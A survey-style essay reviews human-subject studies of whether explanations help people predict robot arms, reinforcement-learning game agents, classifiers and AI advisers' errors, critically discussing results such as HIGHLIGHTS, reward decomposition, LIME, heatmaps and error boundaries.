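A robot can also show or name the object it has inferred, which avoids the problem of the middle cup. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this with 25 people who steered a real arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. In two, a tablet drew a box around the inferred object, or boxes around all the candidates with the robot's confidence in each. In the other two, a voice in the participant's headphones named the inferred object, or read out the likely candidates with the robot's confidence in each.

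All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the participant's and reduced how often the robot changed its inference. The same program inferred the goal throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. Presumably they saw or heard that the robot had inferred the wrong object and corrected it sooner. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure, so apparently knowing the robot's best guess was enough and the confidence figures added little.

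Participants said that visual feedback helped them understand the robot's plan better than speech did, and that they trusted the robot more when they had visual feedback. For the shelving task, 52% preferred the display with all the candidates. For the recycling task, which had more objects and clutter, only 16% preferred that display, and 48% preferred the single box. One participant had liked the confidence figures in the shelving task but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" in the recycling task. Hardly anyone chose the voice that read out confidence figures, and some found it distracting.

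Belsare and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the arm would do, and there would have been little left to predict about its goal because a screen marked the inferred object. They also did not include legible motion, so their experiment can't show whether a label works better than an exaggerated reach. Liu and colleagues prefer motion partly because a screen takes the user's eyes off the arm. A few of Belsare and colleagues' participants liked the brief spoken labels because they didn't have to look away from the arm.

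## Game-playing agents: predicting the next move

A robot arm's reach lasts a few seconds and usually has one goal, whereas an agent playing a video game makes hundreds of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Someone watching might want to know its next move, its longer-term priorities, or whether it plays better than another agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats predicting the next action, the sub-goal and the final goal as separate tests. Many experiments on these agents did not ask people to predict a move.

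### What the agent learns

The agents in these experiments used reinforcement learning, which means they tried actions in a simulated game and adjusted their behaviour to collect more reward. Most of them learned a function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After training, such an agent computes Q for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. A neural network usually computes Q, so the agent has no written rules for a person to read.

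Suppose an agent in a war game has to attack one of three objects. The table gives invented values, split by type of reward.

| Object to attack | Damage to enemies | Harm to friends | Total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort | 90 | −20 | 70 |
| Enemy tank | 75 | −10 | 65 |
| Friendly town | 0 | −80 | −80 |

The agent attacks the fort because that option has the highest total estimated reward. An ordinary agent computes only the total for each option, which doesn't show why the fort scored highest. In reward decomposition, designers train the agent to estimate each type of reward separately and add up the estimates. They can then show people the separate estimates as bars on a chart.

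A saliency map colours the parts of the screen that most affected a decision. One way to make a map is to change part of the input, for instance by deleting a tank, and measure how much Q changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists methods based on gradients and on attention mechanisms inside the network. Researchers often use these maps to explain what agents do, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) questioned whether the maps usefully explain behaviour and proposed a way to test the conclusions people draw from them.

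Bars and maps each explain a single decision. Researchers have also shown people clips of the agent in selected situations, and let people choose the situations themselves.

### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people who were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games. The researchers built a simple strategy game so that everyone would face the same decisions. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

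People first saw only the map and the score, and predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. Because the explanation came after the prediction, people could not get the answer from the display and had to learn from earlier decisions how the agent would act in later ones.

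At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure people's mental models. Each of four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, was worth 25%, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors.

The group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

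The predictions showed no such benefit. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group appeared to improve with practice. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to help. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Reward bars may have helped at one point, where the agent ignored a tank that was threatening a friend and attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Of the 19 people who predicted this, 68% had seen the bars.

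At three decision points, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, people without explanations successfully used a simple rule, that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. Some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. Their group also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this group had too much information to cope with. That is plausible, but the researchers picked out these decisions after seeing the results. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce this pattern at three or more of 14 decisions about one time in ten.

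People may describe an agent better but predict it no better because a description earns marks for general principles, while a prediction requires comparing particular amounts. Someone can know that the agent maximises its future score without knowing whether it values a damaged tank above a healthy fort. The scoring may also have favoured people who saw the bars, because the tutorial had introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars, and some may just have been repeating the tutorial.

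The bars did help a few people learn something new, though. Eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the penalties for harming its friends, and all eight had seen the bars. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random in order to explore, and its estimates still included the penalties for those attacks. A programmer would want to know this even if it didn't help anyone predict the next target.

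The researchers report predictions for each decision separately and argue that averaging would cancel out the effects, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small overall gain. But *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) reports that Iyer and colleagues also found no clear advantage from saliency maps in another test of predicting the next action.

### Clips of telling moments

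The obvious way to learn how an agent behaves is to watch it, but most of what it does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that runs the agent and keeps short clips of its most important situations. It measures importance by how much the choice of action matters:

importance(s) = highest Q in s − lowest Q in s

In the war game above, the importance is 70 − (−80) = 150. If all three attacks had been worth about the same, the importance would have been close to zero and the program would probably have left the scene out.

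Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. People watched a five-clip summary of each of two agents and chose which should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one, but they did not predict any moves.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, HIGHLIGHTS clips led to more correct choices than clips of random moments (odds ratio 2.4) or clips from the start of play (odds ratio 12.1). An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. Clips from the start particularly misled people comparing the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and looked as if it would soon lose.

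The most important moments in a game can all look alike, so a second version of the program also selects for variety. It did better than the first version in an experiment with 48 new people on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents (odds ratio 4.2).

People's confidence did not always match their success. In the first experiment, they chose between the middle and best agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may have similar summaries because they act alike in the important situations, even if one is much better overall.

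Huber and colleagues combined clips with saliency maps in an experiment with 133 people. They trained one Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one on rewards only for eating power pills (which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts), and one with a large extra penalty for being eaten. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose the better agent in three pairs. These tasks concern the agents' priorities and ability. Two groups saw clips chosen for importance and variety, and two saw situations the agent commonly met. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

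Without saliency maps, people with well-chosen clips picked the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.6 for people with ordinary clips. The first group was also better at identifying the objects that mattered. Adding the maps made no significant difference to either score. The maps may have helped people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen (p = 0.088) and pick the better agent when the clips were ordinary (p = 0.062).

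Most participants did not mention the maps when justifying their answers. One participant was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around the whole board or one that focused on a small area. Huber and colleagues note that a map of an image classifier only has to show the object behind the label, whereas someone watching a game must also work out how the highlighted areas affect the agent's long-term behaviour.

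They also changed the formula for importance to the highest Q minus the second highest, because their version of the game had nine actions, some of them redundant. The change also matters for predicting the agent's next move. The original formula gives the war game scene a score of 150 because attacking the town would be a disaster. But the agent barely prefers the fort to the tank, so someone who understands it well could still name the wrong target. The new formula gives this scene a score of only 5, and gives higher scores to scenes in which the agent strongly prefers one action.

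### Bars that show priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which reward bars helped participants identify an agent's priorities better than video clips did. One experiment used a highway driving game and had 127 participants, and the other used Pac-Man and had 159. Participants had to say, for example, whether a car valued speeding up more than changing lanes, valued it less, or was indifferent. Some saw video clips of situations chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or by how often they came up. Others saw still images of the same situations with reward bars underneath.

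The bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips led to better answers than ordinary clips only in Pac-Man. Showing the bars with HIGHLIGHTS situations was no better overall than showing them with ordinary situations, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People assessed its priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS situations, 44% with bars and ordinary situations, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% with ordinary clips. These figures are imprecise, but the two lowest are below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so watching the car without the bars may have misled people about its priorities.

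However, people could read the answer almost directly from the bars. If the tallest bar was for speeding up, they could see that this reward mattered most to the car. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Nobody had to predict what the car would do next, which would have required working out how its priorities applied to new traffic. People who saw the bars were right more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

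### Letting people choose what to see

A summary contains whatever its designer considers important. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets people request clips of the agent, so the study directly tests scrutability. Users choose from drop-down menus how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, a car might start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The program turns the request into a logical formula, searches recordings of the agent, and plays up to four matching clips at a time. The menus for the highway game allow 30,000 different requests.

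The researchers first tested whether 40 people from the general public could match requests to clips and to written descriptions. On four of the six multiple-choice questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from mixing up positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

In the second study, people looked for what made an agent go wrong. This is close to a test of foresight, because someone who knows the trigger can predict when the fault will occur. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when it started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers. They then investigated by either making requests or watching up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.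 The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 3.

| Result | Requests (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after investigating | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Three people with HIGHLIGHTS clips had the right answer but gave it up for a vaguer one. They could not look for the cases that would have settled the question, such as the car being above another one in lane 3. People who could make requests could check such cases. One of them first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, then found the trigger after nine requests and 72 clips.

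Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for requests, but 13 people are too few to support that conclusion. If both methods were equally good, the final answers would still favour requests by at least this much about three times in ten. The fault also suited the tool, because a combination of lane and position triggered it, and participants could specify both in the menus. Some participants suspected other causes, such as speed, which they could not check directly with the menus.

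Most people in both groups adjusted their confidence sensibly as they investigated. Three of the five with HIGHLIGHTS clips became less confident because they could not find the clips they needed. Their lower confidence was reasonable, and in practice it might lead someone to watch the car more closely.

### Why behaviour might be a better guide

There is good reason to expect clips to help people predict an agent, because a clip pairs a situation with the agent's action, just as a prediction does. With an explanation of one decision, people still have to work out what the same considerations would lead the agent to do in other situations. In Anderson and colleagues' game, they had to estimate several kinds of reward for each of four targets and add them up.

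The experiments by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues did not test whether clips work better than explanations, because every participant saw clips. They show that well-chosen clips are better than ordinary ones. Clips may also seem more successful than explanations because the researchers asked different questions. Participants in the clip experiments judged agents' ability and priorities, while Anderson and colleagues asked participants to predict the next move. A fair comparison would give one group clips and another explanations, then ask both to predict what the agent would do in the same new situations.

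Huber and colleagues cite two studies, by Huang and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, that asked people to predict an agent's actions after seeing a summary made of clips. People predicted better when the method of choosing clips matched the way they extrapolated from them. After seeing Pac-Man flee a ghost, one person might infer that the agent puts safety first and predict from that, while another might just expect it to flee whenever the board looks similar. The best clips may differ for these two people, and people may extrapolate differently in different settings. Examples also have limits. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites the work on HERB's arm as evidence that people can never fully anticipate some behaviour.

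*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that explaining single decisions can help people predict an agent's next move. The method builds a decision tree that imitates the agent, finds the branch that leads to a particular decision, and uses a language model to describe that branch in words. People predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them about as helpful for predicting as explanations written by a human expert.

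In one of the games, a robot engineer searches a building and clears rubble. If it moves east, it may be heading for rubble it has seen, or it may be exploring every room before it clears anything. People can't tell which from the move alone. An explanation of a single decision can help people predict later ones if it conveys the agent's plan, which a saliency map usually doesn't.

Because the instructions asked people for the next move according to the explanation, this result partly reflects how well they followed the text. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also found that people had trouble spotting invented facts in explanations, so a fluent but false explanation could make their predictions worse without their noticing.

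Other recent studies have addressed different questions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people looked for the cause of an agent's unexpected action. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) worked with experts to study an agent's overall plan in a strategy game. They argue that explaining individual actions adds little in such games, because anyone watching can already see that units are attacking the enemy's base. Their graphs instead show how the numbers of different units affect one another. The experts found the graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategy, though the study was exploratory.

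When several agents work together, explaining each one separately can mislead people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two kinds of explanation. One summarized how the agents coordinate their tasks, and the other showed side-by-side graphs, each highlighting one agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The highlighted sequences may not fit together, because what one agent does depends on the others. People answered questions about coordination better with the summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because the graphs looked like familiar flowcharts.

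## Classifiers: predicting the output from an explanation

A classifier takes in one case, such as a film review or a photograph, and returns a label, while a game-playing agent makes a long series of choices. People predicting a classifier have no plan to work out and often only two possible labels to choose from, so if explanations help people predict any machine, they should help here. Researchers have tested this directly by asking people which label the classifier will give.

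The classifiers in these experiments are small or old by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about what AI systems can do now. The findings about how people use explanations may still apply, because people have changed less than the models have.

### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal explained two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time.

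LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The table shows the LIME explanation for a review that began "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The network wrongly labelled it negative.

| Part of the explanation | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.54 |
| "look" | +0.15 |
| "best" | +0.10 |
| "teenagers" | −0.08 |
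| "they" | −0.12 |
| "cynical" | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.41 |

The total estimates the probability of a positive label, so 0.41, being below one half, gives a negative label. In the counterfactual test, people had to predict the label after "cynical" was changed to "crass" and "serious" to "deliberate". If "crass" has no effect, the total rises to 0.59 and the label becomes positive, but if "crass" lowers the total as much as "cynical" did, the label stays negative. The explanation covers only words in the original review, so people had to guess the effect of the new ones.

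Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of one or two words, that makes the label very likely to stay the same even if other words change. A prototype explanation shows the stored example that most resembles the new case and the words that contributed most to the match. It comes from a network built to classify by resemblance, so it can't simply be added to an existing model. A decision boundary explanation changes the input one step at a time until the label flips. Hase and Bansal also tested a composite of all four.

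Sometimes none of the explanations helped. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. An automatic edit made the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the label became negative. Anchor's rule was the single word "bittersweet", which the edited review no longer contained. LIME's weights were all below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so readers could not tell from them that the label might change. The decision boundary explanation flipped the label with different edits, and the prototype was a review of another film with no important words marked. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

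### What the students gained

Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates in person. All had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some took part twice. The final data covered 2,166 answers from 39 tests, each of which paired one kind of data with one kind of explanation. Before seeing explanations, students predicted the network's label correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records, compared with 50% for guessing.

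The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had explanations. Every answer counts twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
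| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for prototypes. The interval for the composite explanation on reviews runs from 7 points worse to 15 points better, so that explanation may have helped, hurt, or made little difference.

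Also, even if no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05, and two would not be surprising. The simplest correction for 20 comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0025, and neither result is close to that. This correction is too strict when comparisons overlap, but some pairings of data and explanation may have had as few as three students, and intervals based on so few people tend to be too narrow. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are wide.

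Their summary is a little less cautious. It says LIME improved both forward and counterfactual prediction on income records, but the 11.25-point improvement is for the two tests combined. The result for prototypes also combines reviews and income records.

All five changes in the table for the counterfactual test were gains, averaging about 6 points, while the changes for the forward test averaged close to zero. Explanations may help mainly while people can look at them, since students could see them during the counterfactual test but not during the forward test.

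*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that some of the gain may come from practice, because the explanations always came second. But scores hardly changed in the forward test, which used the same order, so practice probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

### Heatmaps that show where but not what

Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person only one kind of explanation. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of saliency map, or heatmap, on photographs. In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the network's labels. They then predicted its labels for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and could look back at the first five as they did so. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking in the photograph and were unrelated to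 the network.

Each of the three tasks used a different network. The first had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people could not tell apart by leaf shape. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the groups.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
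|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions for the huskies and wolves, and three did so for the leaves. None helped with the foxes. The best method also varied. A plain gradient map marks the individual pixels whose brightness or colour most affects the output. It was among the least useful for the snowy backgrounds, where it looked noisy, but among the best for the leaves, where the network relied on fine details such as veins. Grad-CAM marks broad areas, so it is better suited to showing snow than leaf veins.

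Colin and colleagues go too far in suggesting, based on the results with unrelated maps, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People did slightly worse with those maps than with no explanation on two tasks, but slightly better on the leaves.

Colin and colleagues' preferred explanation for why heatmaps failed for the foxes is that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. A map that covers the snow makes the rule obvious, but one that covers a fox's ears leaves people to work out whether the length, shape or colour matters. In support of this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two kinds of image looked more alike. The fox maps were no less faithful to the network than the others and not noticeably more complicated, so neither faithfulness nor complexity seems to explain the failure. Across the tasks, the more faithful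 methods were, if anything, slightly less useful.

This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to settle it. The researchers chose the foxes because the network made many mistakes on them, so there may have been no simple rule to learn.

In *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), some of the same researchers tried to supply the missing "what". Their method finds recurring visual features in a network, called concepts, and illustrates each with pieces of photographs. For example, when a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the method traced this to concepts resembling dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling. In tests with people, the concepts brought a significant improvement on only two of the same three tasks.

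### A formula in plain view

Some models are simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people and a model that estimated the prices of flats in New York. It returns a number instead of a label, but people still had to predict its output for new cases. The simpler version used only two facts about each flat:

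price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each saw this two-fact formula, a longer one with eight facts, a two- or eight-fact model whose formula was hidden, or no model. The models gave the same rounded price for almost every flat, so essentially only the presentation differed. After studying ten examples, people guessed the model's price for each of 12 new flats. They then saw that price and estimated what the flat had sold for.

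People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output much better than the others (p < 0.001). They only had to do the sum. People who saw the long formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

Seeing the formula did not help people catch the model's mistakes. One invented flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same with 750 new people when the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels.

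People who could not see a formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the flat's strange layout, so they underestimated the price it would predict. This mistake may have helped them price the flat more sensibly themselves.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the formula again made people worse at correcting mistakes, unless they saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with people too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but overload should also have made the long formula more harmful than the short one, and the number of facts had no strong effect on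 whether people caught mistakes. Alternatively, a price may look more justified when people can see how it was calculated.

The visible formula did help the researchers, who could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the flats accordingly. Someone with time to study a formula can use it to anticipate mistakes that a person working through a list of flats may miss.

### Human prediction studies since 2025

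The evidence remains mixed, but newer experiments clarify when explanations help. They do not test newer kinds of classifier. One used a small neural network and another a simulated classifier.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some people were given an explanation as rules in a decision tree, others as weights to multiply and add up, and others as a mixture. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. The researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, which means anyone who followed it exactly would score 90%.

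People correctly predicted the network's output for 79% of mushrooms and 75% of wines with the rules in view, but for 64% of each from memory. Weights were easier to remember, and accuracy with them did not differ significantly by whether people could see them or had to remember them. Which format worked better depended on the data. For wines, people working from memory did better with weights (72%) than with rules (64%). For mushrooms, where the network's behaviour was less like a simple sum, people with the explanation in view did better with rules (79%) than with weights (66%).

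People also had to change one attribute to flip the network's label, which is close to the original form of counterfactual simulation. For wines, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. Evidently, people can use an explanation to predict a label and still struggle to work out from it what would change that label.

Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results do not show how much either format helps compared with no explanation. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 300 people who failed questions about the display, almost as many as they included, so accuracy in the general public would probably be lower.

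Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked how accurate a heatmap has to be. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated classifier would label each one A or B. A peak in a certain part of the line meant A, and a valley there meant B. That part moved from line to line, among many similar peaks and valleys. Participants saw heatmaps meant to mark it, and each group's heatmaps overlapped the correct part by a fixed amount.

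| Overlap with the right part | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Chance was 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct were nearly useless. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

This seems to conflict with Colin and colleagues' finding that more faithful heatmaps were no more useful. But they compared methods whose maps also differed in appearance and detail, whereas Baer and colleagues changed only what the map highlighted. Faithfulness probably does matter, even if other differences between methods hide its effect.

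Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people were right at least 80% of the time, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could correctly describe what the classifier was detecting. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, by contrast, explanations helped people describe the agent but not predict it. It would therefore be unwise to use either skill as a substitute for the other.

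### Concepts in text classifiers and decision aids

Since Fel and colleagues' work, most studies of concept explanations have measured something other than whether people can predict a model's output. Bogani (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, reports two experiments with 705 people. The networks first detected recognisable concepts in the input and then used them to choose a label, and people could change the concepts to see the effect. This sometimes made people's decisions more accurate, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used the controls.

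*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that people corrected the concepts less often over time, and interprets this as a sign that they were forming a mental model of the system. They could also have been losing interest, though non-experts kept making more corrections when the concepts were wrong. Asking people to predict the system's output would have shown whether they had formed such a model.

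*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict the model's labels for 20 beer reviews and 20 news items. But people saw the explanation for each item they were predicting, and they could have scored 80% to 90% just by giving the true labels.

Fel and colleagues had already tested concept explanations by simulatability, using photographs, when Poché and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had done so. Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people in their own test, and have since found that such stand-ins can bypass the explanations. We still know little about whether concepts help people predict a text classifier's output.

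### Liking an explanation and predicting from it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's plausibility, or how coherent and understandable it seems to people, from its usefulness and faithfulness. Ratings of explanations mostly measure plausibility.

Hase and Bansal asked students to answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME averaged 5.4 for income records, where it did help. But the composite explanation averaged 5.1 and improved accuracy by only a third of a point. Prototypes had the lowest rating for income records, 4.2, although they were the most helpful explanations in the counterfactual test overall.

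For individual answers about film reviews, accuracy at a rating of 5 was between 3 points lower and 5 points higher than at a rating of 4, and the range for income records was almost the same. This rules out a very strong link between ratings and accuracy, but not a modest one.

Baer and colleagues found that people's sense of understanding was least informative when the explanations were bad. Among those whose heatmaps were only 55% correct, accuracy was close to chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps. Ratings of understanding correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly little or not at all otherwise. Outside an experiment, people seldom know how correct an explanation is, so they can't tell whether to trust their sense of understanding.

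## Predicting when an AI system will be wrong

Someone deciding whether to accept a system's answer mainly needs to know whether it will be right. A doctor who knows that a program misjudges young patients with low blood pressure can check those cases and accept the rest, even if the doctor can't predict what the program will recommend for any patient. Predicting whether an answer will be right involves only two possibilities, fewer than predicting an agent's next move, but failures are usually rarer than successes, so people have fewer examples of them to learn from.

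### Error boundaries

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define a system's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. (A classifier's decision boundary, by contrast, separates cases it labels differently.) A user's mental model of the system includes a guess at where the error boundary lies. If the guess is off, the user will accept some wrong answers or reject some right ones.

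Bansal and colleagues expected three things to affect how easily people learn the boundary. The first is its simplicity. "Young with low blood pressure" is one combination of conditions to remember, and adding "or old with high blood pressure" makes two. The second is its consistency, meaning whether the system always fails when the conditions hold and never fails otherwise. The third is the number of features that describe each case, because any feature could be causing the errors.

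Whether a program's errors seem consistent depends partly on what the user can see. Errors that follow a strict rule may still look random to a doctor if the rule depends on a test result the doctor doesn't have.

### Learning where an adviser fails

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with an online game. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI adviser called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Participants could accept the recommendation or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

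The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could not judge an object for themselves. This makes the game a better test of foresight than the vehicle experiments in Western Australia, where students could catch a mistake by redoing the calculation.

People generally got closer to the best possible score with practice, but the learning could be uneven. Marvin, the AI system, failed on all small circles. One participant first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. The participant then made another mistake with a small red circle before treating all small circles alike.

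Participants earned more when one combination of conditions described Marvin's errors than when two did. Scores also generally fell as the number of features rose. But for a given number of features, scores were higher when the combination contained more conditions, even though the researchers define such an error boundary as more complex. They suggest this happened because the errors became more specific. The number of combinations may therefore matter more than the number of conditions in each.

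People also did better when Marvin failed only on objects that met the conditions. In two versions of the game, it failed on 85% or 70% of those objects and never on the others, and the share of people choosing the best action rose with practice towards 100%. When Marvin failed on 85% of those objects and also on 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this difference. In that last version, even someone who had learned the conditions perfectly would gain an average of only 1 cent by accepting a recommendation on an object that didn't meet them (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a cautious person might press the button every time.

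Each version of the game had 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried but failed to learn. The comparisons between versions are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

People who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes game-playing AIs with planted faults. One stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could use their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one with complicated behaviour.

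### When an update moves the errors

What people have learned about a system's errors can become wrong when its developer updates it. Bansal and colleagues studied this in a companion paper, also from 2019, which has a shorter version called *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

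Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new one is right on 90, but wrong on 10 that the old one got right. Both are right on 70 cases, so the compatibility is 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875.

The table applies the payoffs from the Marvin game to this example.

| Version | What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Accepts the 80 cases it gets right | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
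| New | Accepts the same 80 cases | 70 | 10 | $1.20 |
| New | Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | $2.00 |
| New | Accepts the 90 cases it gets right | 90 | 0 | $3.60 |

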